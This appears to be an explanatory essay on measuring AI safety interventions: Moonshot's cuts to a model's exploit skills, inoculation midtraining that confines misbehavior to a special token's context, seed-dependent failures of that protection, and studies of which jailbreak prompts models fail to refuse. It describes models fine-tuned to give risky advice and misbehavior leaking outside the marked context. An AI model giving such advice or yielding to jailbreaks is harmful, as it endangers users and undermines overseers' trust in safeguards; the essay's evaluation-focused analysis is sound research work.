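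Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the version without the cuts solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

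All four percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. With 21 tasks, the uncut version would have solved 19 and the released model 17, and an unpaired 95% interval for the drop would be about ±21 points. Even in the most favorable case for detecting a drop, where the released model solved no task that the uncut version failed, the p-value would be 0.5. In that same case, a drop of this size would need at least 63 tasks to be significant. The evidence that the data cuts reduced the target ability may therefore be weak.

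On ordinary coding, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra, 58.2% |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | 61.2% | Kimi K3, 55.95% |

These scores show that the released model codes well, but not how much the cuts reduced its performance. Measuring that requires a comparison with the uncut version, which Moonshot has published only for the exploit test. Kimi K3's score is the wrong baseline because that model had far less training of this kind. Using it would also make the company seem to have increased the model's hacking ability, from 33.3% to 81.0%. Outside researchers can test the released model, but they would also need the uncut version to make the comparison themselves.

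A model could also keep strong general coding scores while getting worse at defensive security. Maier reports that Moonshot argues open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Testing the model on reviewing and repairing such code would be a good near-domain control for this intervention.

Comparisons are simpler when a developer offers one model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Because the underlying model is the same, a gap between their scores on a shared benchmark can come only from the safeguards, the test settings or the randomness of sampled answers, and not from a training seed.

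### Error bars over fine-tuning styles

A safeguard can also be designed to depend on context. O'Brien, Young and colleagues studied training data that teach a model something useful and something harmful at the same time (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026). They wanted the model to keep the useful part and confine the harmful part to a special context.

Their method adds a new token to the model's vocabulary. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and chat training, the model reads invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a context marked by that token. The team midtrained an open Nvidia model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice, with the new token in the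 system prompt. They then tested it without the token.

The model gave risky advice in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same kind of system prompt but no special midtraining. On broader tests of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. A simpler method, adding an explicit request for bad advice to the fine-tuning prompts, worked at least as well overall.

To check general ability, O'Brien and colleagues averaged eight benchmarks:

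- **Knowledge and science:** MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and PopQA
- **Mathematics:** GSM8K and AIME 2025
- **Other abilities:** PIQA for commonsense, IFEval for following instructions and CUTE for handling the letters in words

The suite doesn't test for false refusals or coding ability, although a quarter of the chat-training conversations were about software engineering. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the eight-benchmark average by 0.4 points. The team ran all eight benchmarks under a plain system prompt without the token, which matches the intended use. In their safety tests, though, prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the misbehavior, and the benchmark average doesn't show whether general ability changes under such prompts.

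The composite has error bars, but they don't measure seed noise. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each midtrained model on five versions of the risky-advice data, in which the answers were in their original form, in German, in capital letters, in Shakespearean English or in verse. Each bar is the standard error across these five models. The composite score for style *k* can be written as

Yₖ = μ + m + sₖ + eₖ,

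where μ is the method's average score, *m* is the chance effect of the midtraining run, sₖ is the effect of the style, and eₖ is the remaining noise from fine-tuning and testing. All five models share one midtraining run, so *m* is the same for each and adds nothing to the spread. The standard error therefore estimates

√((σ_s² + σ_e²)/5),

whereas complete reruns with *n* midtraining seeds and one style would give √((σ_m² + σ_e²)/n).

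The error bars can therefore be too long or too short. They include differences between styles, which are not due to chance. A model that has learned to answer in capital letters or in German may break IFEval's formatting rules, and it would do so again in a rerun. Suppose five models without the intervention scored 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 in the five styles, and the midtrained models scored exactly one point less in each. Both means would have a standard error of 0.7, and the bars would overlap even though the midtrained models did worse in every style. Comparing the models style by style would reveal the loss, but would not rule out one unlucky midtraining run as the cause.

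One result suggests how large *m* may be for the safety scores. In a separate experiment on the amount of data, the team repeated the midtraining on a new sample of documents totaling 300 million tokens. The rate of risky advice was 26%, compared with 21% in the main experiment. A full run at this size takes about 690 GPU-hours, so a few repeats would have taken far less compute than repeating the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*.

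O'Brien and colleagues cautiously conclude from the composite that a catastrophic loss of general ability does not explain their safety results. Scores on the eight benchmarks support this well, since they stay in a narrow band for most comparisons. Ruling out a loss of one or two points would require repeated midtraining runs.

### Protection also varies with the seed

In other experiments, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the last fine-tuning step with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for giving risky advice. They did repeat this training with different seeds, and their error bars cover that variation. They warn that results differed greatly between runs, which the averages don't show. The protection held on every seed with only one of their unsafe-behavior document sets. With the others, and with the simpler prompting method, misbehavior spread outside the special context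 in at least one run.

In the version that also rewarded following instructions, the model's ability to follow them rose steadily in every run. An average over seeds describes such a result well, but it can misrepresent a safeguard that works on two seeds and fails on the third. Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that repeated runs could overturn published claims that a safeguard withstands further training.

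The pretraining seed also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models of a billion weights each, using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes (choices of training text and filtering). They gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, producing 150 models. Each of these models answered 3,212 prompts designed to get past refusals, 20 times per prompt. The team calculated the share of each model's answers to each prompt that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between every pair of models, correcting for sampling noise.

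| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The set of prompts a model refuses therefore depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe, and it changes very little with a new safety-training seed.

The correlations don't measure how often a model refuses overall. Two models would correlate perfectly even if one refused ten percentage points less often on every prompt. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in overall refusal rate between models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed. Among models with the same recipe, the pretraining run accounts for about 63% of the variance, so repeating the safety training on one pretrained model, however many times, could remove at most 37%. These shares are rough. The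 95% interval for the pretraining run's 32% share is 16 to 59%.

Fixing the pretraining seed doesn't make a model's refusals reproducible. The team pretrained one model twice more with its original seed on their own machines. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did. Tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic produced a different pattern of refusals. Using the same seed to train with and without an intervention may therefore cancel little of the noise in refusal tests.

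A developer who pretrains a model again, even on the same data, has to repeat the safety tests prompt by prompt. False refusals may need retesting too, but the main results cover only harmful requests. Chang and colleagues' full set also has 1,774 harmless prompts, seven times as many as Chen and colleagues used for SVGT. Running them on pairs of models would show whether a new pretraining run changes which harmless questions the model refuses.
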